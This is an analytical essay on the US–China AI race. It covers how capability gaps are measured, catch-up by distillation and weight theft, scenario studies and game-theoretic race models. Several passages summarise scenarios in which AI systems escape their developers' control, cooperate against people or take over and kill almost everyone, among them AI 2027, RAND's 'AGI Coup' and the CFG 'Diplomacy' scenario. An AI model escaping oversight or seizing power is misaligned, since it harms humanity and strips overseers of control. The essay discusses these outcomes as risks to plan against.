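CAISI estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. It then finds the American model whose ability matches the Chinese model's and counts the months between their releases. On the ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

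Percentages make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, and by October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage gap is a poor guide to how long it takes to catch up, because any two good models will get similar marks on an easy test. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of school mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the tests DeepSeek chose itself, its model was only about two months behind.

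Measuring the gap in months also has problems because laboratories release models in jumps, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The result depends on whether an analyst compares a model with the nearest better one, the nearest worse one or a smooth trend line. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. But it also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months.

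Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, led some observers to conclude that China had closed the gap with the United States. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the model's hacking abilities, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 may have been very close to the frontier in ordinary office and coding work but further behind in the skills that matter most to a military rival.

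In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could grow again, to nine months, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. All of these figures compare released models, so they understate the lead that matters for recursive self-improvement if an American laboratory has a much stronger model that it uses only for its own research.

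### How a follower catches up

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is the cheapest way to catch up. The leader has already paid for the experiments needed to make its model answer well, and the follower gets the results without repeating most of the work.

A distilled model can be uneven, because it learns best the skills that the follower thought to ask about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Distillation also requires access to the leader's model. When a laboratory sells its best model to millions of customers, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. Keeping the model private prevents this, but the laboratory then gives up the income and other benefits of deployment.

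A spy who steals a model's weights gets the complete model, including abilities that distillation would miss. The weights of a large model can fit on a single hard drive. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Theft would let the follower catch up immediately, but the leader could move ahead again with its next model. Stokes wants the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, though he acknowledges that American intelligence agencies have not been organised for that sort of spying for decades.

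Methods can leak without theft. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and talk to one another, and sometimes competitors can find the right direction just from the news that an approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scored 139 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137 for o1-mini, although OpenAI had by then released a better version that scored 143. A leaked method can help a follower for longer than a stolen model, which goes out of date, because the method can improve every model the follower trains afterwards.

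Hardware is much harder to copy. Drexel points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Soviet spies had obtained much of the bomb's design by 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants to turn it into plutonium. China faces a similar problem with advanced chips, because copying a chip's design would not give it a factory that can make the chip. It also needs engineers who know how to keep a factory's yields high or a cluster of thousands of chips running, and they learn much of this through practice.

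But a follower needs less hardware to match an older frontier model than the leader needed to build it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored 145 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5, released three months earlier, scored 150. A speculative estimate puts its training at 16 times as many operations. The American lead in chips has therefore produced a lead of months in models.

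An advantage in compute matters more once both countries start running their models. If China matched the United States' model by stealing it but had only a fifth of the compute, roughly the ratio in May 2025, it could run only a fifth as many copies. That would matter a great deal if the copies were doing AI research, because the United States could still have five times the research workforce.

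China also has many laboratories that could copy American models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. If the United States stopped one Chinese company from distilling American models, another might succeed and then publish its own model's weights for the rest to use.

The writer Dan Wang concludes that American superintelligence would not produce a lasting monopoly. In a passage quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely unless the advantage is "decisive immediately". The institute's Sam Roggeveen replies that being first with the atomic bomb mattered enormously during the Second World War and much less in the Cold War. A short lead helps most when a state is already fighting or is willing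 to attack before the lead runs out.

### What a six-month lead is worth

In the earlier example, two states follow the same path six months apart. As long as capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and its lead does not become more valuable.

Now suppose that AI speeds up its own development, so that each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, and so on, for a total of 24 months. If the leader starts at 1, its capability after *t* months is 24 ÷ (24 − *t*), which grows without limit as *t* approaches 24. Once the follower starts, six months after the leader, its capability is 24 ÷ (30 − *t*). The leader is then 1 + 6 ÷ (24 − *t*) times as capable as the follower.

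| Months since the leader started | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage | Advantage if capability doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.7 | 3 times | 1.4 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.2 | 5 times | 1.4 times |
| 23.25 | 32 | 3.6 | 9 times | 1.4 times |

Capability cannot become infinite, and progress would slow at some point as developers ran short of chips, data or time for experiments. Suppose that capability stops rising at 32. The leader reaches that level after 23.25 months, and the follower catches up six months later. The leader is at least four times as capable for only five months, from month 22 to month 27. To gain a lasting advantage, it would have to use those months to stop the follower or to gain something that the follower could not match later.

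If AI capabilities double at a steady rate, a state gains little by arriving first. Its rival will have the same system six months later, and the two may then spend years learning to use it. This favours the state that deploys it more widely. A state with few chips may do well as a fast follower, letting its rival pay to develop frontier systems and then copying them.

Accelerating progress makes a concentrated push look more attractive, but only to a state that can act within months. A cyberattack might be possible in that time, but building new factories and reorganising an army would probably take longer, unless AI could do both much faster than people do. If Fearon is right about deterrence, a nuclear-armed rival would survive the five months and catch up.

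Secrecy also becomes more valuable when progress accelerates. If spies cut the follower's delay from six months to two, the leader's advantage under steady doubling falls from 1.4 to 1.1. With accelerating progress, its advantage at month 21 falls from 3 to 1.7, and a few months later the loss is much larger. A state that expects acceleration has a strong reason to keep its best models off the market, even if that slows deployment.

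Governments would struggle to tell which path they were on. After 12 months the leader's capability has doubled either way. After 18 months it has reached 4 if progress is accelerating and 2.8 if it is not, but by then only six months remain. The steady rise that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 showed no sign of acceleration, though acceleration could begin later, once AI does most of the research. Stokes recommends that the United States develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. In this example, it would be most useful to track how long each doubling takes, because the gap between the two states barely changes until it is almost too late to respond.

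## Which strategy fits which future?

Governments have to decide how to use their chips long before they know how fast AI will advance or how easily a rival could copy it. To help them, several groups have written scenarios, stories about possible futures that a planner can test a policy against. *Trajectories to 2036*, an early set, describes several paths to that year.

Later studies point to very different strategies, mostly because they differ on a handful of assumptions. The clearest place to start is a framework that makes those assumptions explicit.

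### Three questions, eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) sort possible futures by three questions. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman used to build AI systems for the US government.

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for a long time at "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which might be superb at mathematics and coding but poor at judgement?
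- Will breakthroughs be hard or easy to copy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on adoption and waiting to copy American breakthroughs?

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds. The table summarises what the essay recommends for the United States in each.

| World | Superintelligence? | Copying | China | Frontier development | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
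| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Possibly a new Manhattan Project | Secondary to secrecy and strict export controls |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | High spending, but no crash programme | Selective, mainly to allies |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | High spending, matched by new defences | Secondary to keeping AI from terrorists and rogue states |
| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Some case for holding back, though risky | High priority, along with robotics |
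| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Steady long-term investment | High priority at home, in the armed forces and abroad |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | No urgency, because the lead is comfortable | Broad use at home, careful sharing abroad |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Keep up with China or move faster | Top priority, and a core part of foreign policy |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Led by private investment that follows expected sales | Top priority |

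The essay considers a crash programme only in World One, because the case for one depends on the answers to all three questions. Without superintelligence, the gains are too small to justify the programme. If copying is easy, rivals will soon have whatever a national project builds. If China isn't racing, the United States can move towards superintelligence more slowly and stop to make its systems safe.

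Suppose a government puts the chance of superintelligence at 60%, the chance that copying is hard at 40% and the chance that China is racing at 50%. If the three are independent, World One has a probability of 12%. But Sullivan and Feldman accept that China's decision will depend partly on how its leaders judge the first two questions. If China is 90% likely to race once superintelligence looks achievable and hard to copy, the probability rises to about 22%.

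World Two is therefore less stable than it looks. According to the essay, China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, and it might well start earlier if it saw the breakthrough coming. A government that planned for a relaxed rival could end up in World One.

In World Three, a state that waits to copy its rivals is vulnerable until it catches up, even if that takes only a few months. Sullivan and Feldman therefore recommend racing "defensively", with the United States staying at the frontier while strengthening its protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Private companies might not pay for this, however, because investors see little point in funding a breakthrough that rivals will copy before it makes a profit. The easier copying is, the more of the cost may fall on the government.

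A policy that helps in one world can also do harm in another. In World Five, export controls help to preserve an American lead. In World Seven, China could copy American technology despite the controls, so the controls might only make American systems harder to sell abroad. The essay suggests that in that world the United States might publish or widely license safe versions of key systems, which would be a serious mistake in World One.

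The framework's goal is American advantage, but a Chinese planner could also use it by asking whether the United States is racing. If copying is easy, China can let American companies pay for the breakthroughs and then deploy copies in its factories. If copying is hard and superintelligence is possible, China could lose its independence by waiting. American efforts to make copying harder, such as chip controls, would therefore give China a stronger reason to race.

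Time is the most important thing the three questions leave out. If superintelligence is possible but 20 years away, a government that expects a war within five years has good reason to act as if it were in World Five. The essay also doesn't have separate worlds for safe and dangerous superintelligence, although it suggests adding them if superintelligence comes within reach.

### One leader or many?

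A second way to sort the futures is by how many actors control the technology. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) arrange eight scenarios by whether several actors or only one leads AGI development, and by who gains power as a result. The RAND study, published that July, drew on 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers.

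| Result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the US and its allies adopt AGI fastest | *The New '90s*: the US government controls AGI and limits its spread |
| US adversaries gain | *Cold War 2*: the US and China build roughly equal systems | *Authoritarian Advantage*: China deploys AGI widely and exports it |
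| Both lose power | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI is cheap, and criminals and companies get it too | *The AGI Coup*: AI systems escape human control |
| Development halts or slows | *The Corked Bottle*: an accident leads to a treaty, which both sides skirt | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China takes military risks to stop the US pulling ahead |

The two scenarios in which the United States gains call for nearly opposite policies. In the first, several countries develop AGI, and it helps defenders about as much as attackers. The United States pulls ahead because its companies, universities and armed forces adopt AGI quickly while export controls hold its rivals back. Wide deployment also makes society safer by giving ordinary organisations better tools against cyberattacks.

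In *The New '90s*, AI is much better at finding flaws in software than at fixing them. The US government therefore takes direct control of development and decides against wide release. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. A government choosing between the two policies would want to know whether AI favours attack or defence, a question that is not among Sullivan and Feldman's three.

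*Authoritarian Advantage* is the scenario that best supports the case for wide deployment. China gains influence by using AI throughout its economy, replacing low-skilled workers with robots, and selling surveillance systems and infrastructure to Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Meanwhile, unemployment, disinformation and unrest weaken the United States. Some of these problems come from automation, so a state that deploys AI quickly may also need to spend heavily on helping its people adjust.

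The scenario assumes that AGI suits authoritarian governments. Autocrats often get poor advice because subordinates are afraid to tell them the truth, and a truthful AI adviser might solve that problem. Pavel and colleagues compare this idea to the Cold War fear that Soviet planning would outperform market economies, which turned out to be wrong. The AI could also give the same bad advice faster if an autocrat trained it to agree with official policy.

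RAND counts *Cold War 2* as a gain for American adversaries because the United States loses its earlier advantage, even though it and China end up roughly level. A Chinese government might be satisfied with that, while an American government that defined success as staying ahead would consider it a failure. The two governments could therefore agree on how likely each scenario is and still choose different strategies.

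The study also leaves open whether leading in technology would bring any geopolitical advantage. A follower might get most of AI's benefits unless a compute shortage stopped it from catching up. In that case, control of chips could matter more than being first to a breakthrough.

### How would each side divide its chips?

Few scenario studies track chip use closely enough to show what a push would take away from deployment. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describe five scenarios that do so in some detail. They sort the scenarios mainly by how fast AI improves and how concentrated its development is, and give each one two endings.

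The growth figures in the table are starting assumptions about how much the compute used for the largest training run increases each year. This growth then slows in every scenario, and fastest in *Plateau*.

| Scenario | Yearly growth in compute at the start | Research and deployment |
|---|---|---|
| *Plateau* | 2.5 times | Progress stalls, and companies turn to smaller, cheaper models |
| *Big AI* | 3 times | A few American companies sell AI agents that spread through daily life |
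| *Diplomacy* | 3.25 times | An AI escapes its developer's control, and the US and China later restrict public releases |
| *Arms race* | 3.25 times | Each government pools its country's laboratories in a state-backed project |
| *Take-off* | 3.5 times | Companies move compute from customers to automated research |

These differences compound quickly. If growth did not slow, the largest training run would grow about 100-fold in five years at 2.5 times a year, and about 500-fold at 3.5 times a year.

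*Arms race* comes closest to a concentrated push. In 2026 the US president starts a secret partnership with the three leading AI companies, using government-owned data centres cut off from the internet. Only about 200 people know of it, and the companies direct most of their other staff towards commercial products. China responds by merging its AI companies into a consortium, pooling their compute and ordering its main chipmaker to prioritise AI chips over phone chips.

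In the Centre for Future Generations' scenario, the pooled compute is not enough for China, so it steals the weights of several American models in 2027. It catches up within months but struggles to run the stolen models efficiently on Chinese chips. It uses the stolen models to help train its own, and by the following year it has fallen somewhat behind again. China still has the advantage in drones, factories and electricity, so neither side can be sure its strengths would decide a war.

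During this race, the armed forces still get autonomous drones and planning systems, but the leading laboratories release few new models to the public. A concentrated push might therefore hinder AI adoption less in an army than in a hospital or a small company.

In *Take-off*, companies move towards a push before either government asks them to. Each fears that a competitor will automate AI research first, so it limits how much customers can use its models and gives the compute this frees to its researchers. By mid-2026, AI agents have doubled the pace at which American laboratories improve their algorithms. Overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast, because the laboratories lack the compute to run more experiments at once, and adding more AI researchers would help little without it.

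In this scenario, rivalry at first keeps the best systems inside the laboratories but eventually leads to very wide deployment. The US president worries about how much power the leading company has gathered and asks it to release its best model in return for government contracts and fewer legal obstacles. Two months later, a Chinese company publishes the weights of two powerful models, partly because it fears that American firms will dominate the world.

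An agreement can also limit deployment without stopping research. In *Diplomacy*, the United States and China agree to stop releasing more capable models to the public but allow internal development. This would keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it would also preserve much of the race between the two governments and deprive their economies of the models' benefits.

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute and nationalises its AI research in 2026. DeepCent leads the resulting collective, which soon controls nearly half of the country's AI compute, and over 80% of new chips go to a huge site beside a nuclear power station.

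In the scenario, American compute stays divided among competing companies, but OpenBrain alone has about 20% of the world's total by 2027. Even if China put all its chips into one project, OpenBrain would still have more. OpenBrain keeps its second major model, Agent-2, for its own research until China steals it. Later it sells a smaller version of the next model to the public while using far more powerful systems internally. In a compute forecast published with the scenario, leading companies shift compute away from customers and the first stage of training, and towards running experiments and producing artificial training data.

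*AI 2027* also has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing with AI systems it doesn't properly understand, and the systems eventually take over and kill almost everyone. In the other, the US president uses emergency powers to move other American companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The larger share lets it replace the dangerous system with a safer one without losing to China. Pooling compute can therefore give a state time to slow down, but only if its leaders choose to do so.

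The forecasts behind the story have moved a long way in both directions. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model that put the full automation of coding roughly three years later than its previous model. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 moved the dates much closer. It forecasts AI capable of replacing the best human AI researchers by the end of 2027, close to the original story's date, unless people deliberately slow development substantially. Neither revision is evidence about whether governments would pool their compute as the story describes.

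### Where does an unrestrained race lead?

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) looks at what happens if superpowers race and no international agreement stops them. It concludes that, if overwhelmingly powerful AI is feasible, the race ends in one of three ways:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over the world.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a major war.
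- People lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or another permanent catastrophe.

The argument depends on AI automating the main bottlenecks in AI research, after which the leader's advantage can only grow. A rival that knows how far ahead the leader is can see that its position will only get worse, so it has a strong reason to attack early.

On this view, wide deployment matters little in the long run because skill at AI research determines every other kind of power. But given the paper's three outcomes, governments have little reason to welcome the race, since a state that reaches the frontier first can still lose control or come under attack.

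This model doesn't allow for Sullivan and Feldman's World Three, where both superpowers can have superintelligence because the follower copies the leader. The paper's conclusion holds only if the leader gains a decisive advantage before its rival steals the technology or progress reaches a limit. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, the follower caught up six months after the leader reached the limit. Permanent dominance depends on what the leader can do before the follower catches up.

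The paper also considers middle powers, which cannot win the race themselves. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay the race by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A middle power might instead ally with one superpower and hope that superpower wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

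That wager can easily fail. Suppose the chosen ally has a 50% chance of winning, a 70% chance of keeping control of its AI if it wins, and a 70% chance of avoiding a major war. If we can multiply these chances, the wager succeeds about 25% of the time. Even if it succeeds, the middle power would have no way to make the winner respect its independence. For most countries, persuading the superpowers not to race therefore matters more than choosing between a push and wide deployment.

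If AI levels off before it can automate AI research, no single factor determines who wins, and *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* does not offer detailed forecasts. Four of Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds cover this case, and their advice varies across the four. A government that thinks superintelligence is unlikely will get more help from their essay than from the model.

The Centre for Future Generations rejects part of this middle ground. In its methodology, it excludes a US–China arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, arguing that AI would not become a high enough national priority. It defines the arms race narrowly, requiring both governments to launch projects worth more than $10 billion to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Even under that definition, the exclusion is hard to defend, because governments act on what they expect. A government that wrongly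 expected AI to automate research soon might start such a project anyway. In 1942, for example, American scientists feared a German bomb programme that was about to be scaled back. Governments should therefore include Worlds Five and Seven, in which China races although AI never becomes superintelligent, in their plans.

### Planning for more than one future

Sullivan and Feldman advise a government to choose a base case, the world it considers most likely, and test each major policy against it. It should then look at the worlds where a mistake would do the most harm, even if they seem unlikely. Finally, it should hedge by favouring policies that work in several worlds or that it could reverse.

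A rough calculation shows why the most likely world is not always the best guide. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival will soon reach superintelligence, and rates the harm of losing to it at 100 units. A push would prevent that harm but waste 10 units if superintelligence proved impossible. The average loss is 8 units with a push and 20 without one, so the push looks better despite an 80% chance that it is unnecessary.

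If the push also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a war or an AI disaster with a harm of 100, its average harm rises to 23, and holding back becomes the better choice. People who accept the same forecast for superintelligence can still disagree about a push because they expect different responses from the rival or different safety standards.

Officials can practise making such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which RAND presents participants with a fictional AI crisis that threatens American national or economic security. A simulated national security adviser then leads them in working out what the crisis means. Such exercises could help a government find out whether its advisers disagree about the forecast or about how a rival would respond.

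Some investments are useful in almost every future. Sullivan and Feldman list compute, energy, skilled people, basic research, robotics and advanced manufacturing. New power stations can supply a data centre whether it trains frontier models or runs AI for hospitals, so a government can build them before it knows which it will need. Open weights don't allow this flexibility, because nobody can take back a powerful model once a developer has published it. In one ending of the *Plateau* scenario, a research group removes the safeguards from such a model, and criminals use versions of it to attack companies and city governments on a huge scale.

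*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), a RAND paper, proposes that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare to counter new enemy weapons and keep as many options open as it can, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This would limit the harm from a wrong forecast. The strategy may be less useful in World One, where a state that keeps its options open for too long could lose most of them to a rival that commits sooner.

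Sullivan and Feldman also want intelligence agencies to track the pace of frontier progress, how quickly others copy it and how much China invests. At the end of 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones by months, and China's government appeared to be concentrating on adoption. Those observations point to World Four if superintelligence is achievable and World Eight if it is not. Sullivan and Feldman give high priority in both worlds to spreading American systems before China fills the gap, but their view of how much the frontier matters differs between the two. The classification is also uncertain, because chips are much harder to copy than models and some Chinese companies say they are pursuing superintelligence.

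China's reaction is especially hard to predict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a "Light-Touch" approach, in which the US government mostly leaves AI companies alone. It lists China's likely response as an open research question, including whether China would sabotage private companies and whether states have done so before. If China would treat a private race much like a government one, Washington could not move from World One to World Two just by declining to start a national project.

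### How much can scenarios tell a government?

Scenarios are good at exposing what a strategy depends on, but much worse at showing which strategy is right. They can lead an official who supports a crash programme to examine whether copying is really hard, and one who prefers wide deployment to consider what would happen if it were.

None of the three multi-scenario studies gives probabilities for its futures. RAND chose scenarios for their potential impact and included some it considered unlikely. It asked the 26 interviewees which of an earlier set of scenarios seemed most likely, but the published summary describes the themes of their answers without a count. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods and decided against it. Sullivan and Feldman leave the probabilities to policymakers. *AI 2027* comes with forecasts of when key abilities will arrive, but repeated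 revisions to those forecasts show how much they depend on judgement.

The number of scenarios with a given outcome doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Two of RAND's eight scenarios end with the United States in a stronger position, but this doesn't mean it has a 25% chance of success. RAND could have written five favourable scenarios and three unfavourable ones from the same evidence.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a story needs ten events, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. Details such as a stolen model or a secret data centre help planners imagine what might go wrong, but each one makes that exact story less likely. Governments should pay more attention to steps that recur across stories with different assumptions than to any single story.

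Even steps that recur across studies are weak evidence when the same people have influenced several of those studies. The Centre for Future Generations consulted two *AI 2027* authors and used that scenario's compute projections as an upper bound. It also consulted Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank in their report. RAND's study cites *AI 2027* as an example of how AI systems might cooperate against people. These groups were right to exchange ideas, but their agreement counts for less than if they had worked separately.

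The choice of experts can change how a scenario ends. The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. After reviewers suggested that rival states might act more cautiously, it added a second ending in which the United States and China avoid war and settle into an uneasy balance. RAND acknowledges a similar weakness, because most of its interviewees were AI experts, who may have focused too much on the technology and too little on other influences on world politics.

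The Centre for Future Generations also had to simplify, reducing 25 factors to nine yes-or-no variables with 512 possible combinations. It discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. A small group of people could therefore drop a future because they found it hard to believe, as they did with the arms race without automated AI research.

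An advantage of dated scenarios is that we can check them. In *Plateau*, progress flattens by late 2026 as investment dries up. Instead, the largest American technology companies raised their spending plans during the year, and the best models kept improving. In *Arms race*, Chinese companies stop publishing their models' weights by late 2026, but several were still doing so that autumn. Both scenarios could still come true later, because a wrong date does not refute the mechanism behind them. But a government that had based its whole strategy on either one would have had good reason to change it by December 2026.

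*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that governments and experts expect such different things from AI that they could drift into an unmanaged race. A state that regards its data centres as ordinary industry may not realise that its rival sees them as a bid for world domination. By the time events show which state was right, the two may no longer trust each other enough to make an agreement.

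## What do formal models of an AI race predict?

Most formal models of an AI race use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The modeler specifies what each player wants and which moves it can make, then works out mathematically which moves serve it best, whereas a scenario writer chooses what each government does next. A government can use these models to find out which of its guesses, such as how likely superintelligence is or how much it would suffer by coming second, would change its decision and by how much, but it can't use them to check whether those guesses are right.

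### Why hostility makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

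A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. The follower has two payoffs to compare:

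- If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth *s* − Δ.
- If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*).

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

If the leading team is ahead by 0.2, its safety level is 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, but only 0.2 when enmity is 1. This increase in enmity raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though neither team's capability has changed. The leader takes full precautions only when its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

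This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead gives a country time to be careful. But a policy that lengthens the lead can also make the rival more hostile. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33. Nobody has measured leads or enmity in these units, so the model can't show whether real controls have helped or hurt, but it does show that a government should consider both effects.

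### The danger of knowing too much

The most surprising result in *Racing to the Precipice* is about information. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then calculate the chance of disaster under three assumptions about what the teams know. For μ = 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these results:

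| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands takes the same precautions whether it is ahead or behind. When all teams know each other's positions, a leader with a close rival skips precautions to stay ahead.

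The teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. Once each team knows its own capability, knowing its rivals' as well sometimes makes the race safer. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and μ = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own capability and 35% if both teams know both. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability takes large risks in case the rival is stronger. If it knows the rival is even weaker, it can be careful.

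Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, which is an argument for merging projects. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the state of complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true in 2026, when testers publish estimates of how many months separate the best Chinese and American AI systems. If the formal model is right, such estimates could tempt a team that is slightly ahead to take more risks. However, the model describes teams that cannot make agreements. States that want to agree on limits need to know what their rivals are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can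 hinder trust.

### From the prisoner's dilemma to mutual sabotage

In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team races and chooses only how carefully. In later models, a state chooses whether to race. Many of these models start from the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the dilemma, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had stayed silent.

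*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June, applies this to the United States and China through a series of games. In the first game, the two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but each country's best move is to sabotage the other. The table shows a game with the same structure, using illustrative numbers and listing the American payoff first.

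| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. Sabotage is better either way, and China faces the same choice, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3 by cooperating.

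Root then adds "wonder weapons", which an AGI breakthrough might make possible and which would upset the military balance. In the table, the payoff for a successful saboteur might rise from 4 to 10, and its victim's might fall from 0 to −10. Sabotage was already the better move, but now a country that cooperates by mistake could lose far more.

In the next game the two countries meet repeatedly, and Root finds that this makes the rivalry worse. That is unusual, because repetition often helps players cooperate, since a player who cheats now can expect to be punished later. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, explains when repetition fails to help. If both players know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both cheat. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, so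 they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. The study also points out that the arrival of AGI would end the game, perhaps without warning. A country that cheated just before then might never be punished.

Root also lets the countries strike first, which makes the situation even more unstable, because a country that foresees an attack has a reason to attack first.

The outlook improves only in the last version, where Root adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, the spread of AGI to others, and misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). These dangers could make it rational for the two countries to cooperate on stopping AGI from spreading.

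To see how this could happen, suppose that a country which sabotages its rival also rushes its own project, and that if either country does so, both suffer an expected harm of 2. Subtracting 2 from every cell except the one where both cooperate gives a different game:

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **US sabotages** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

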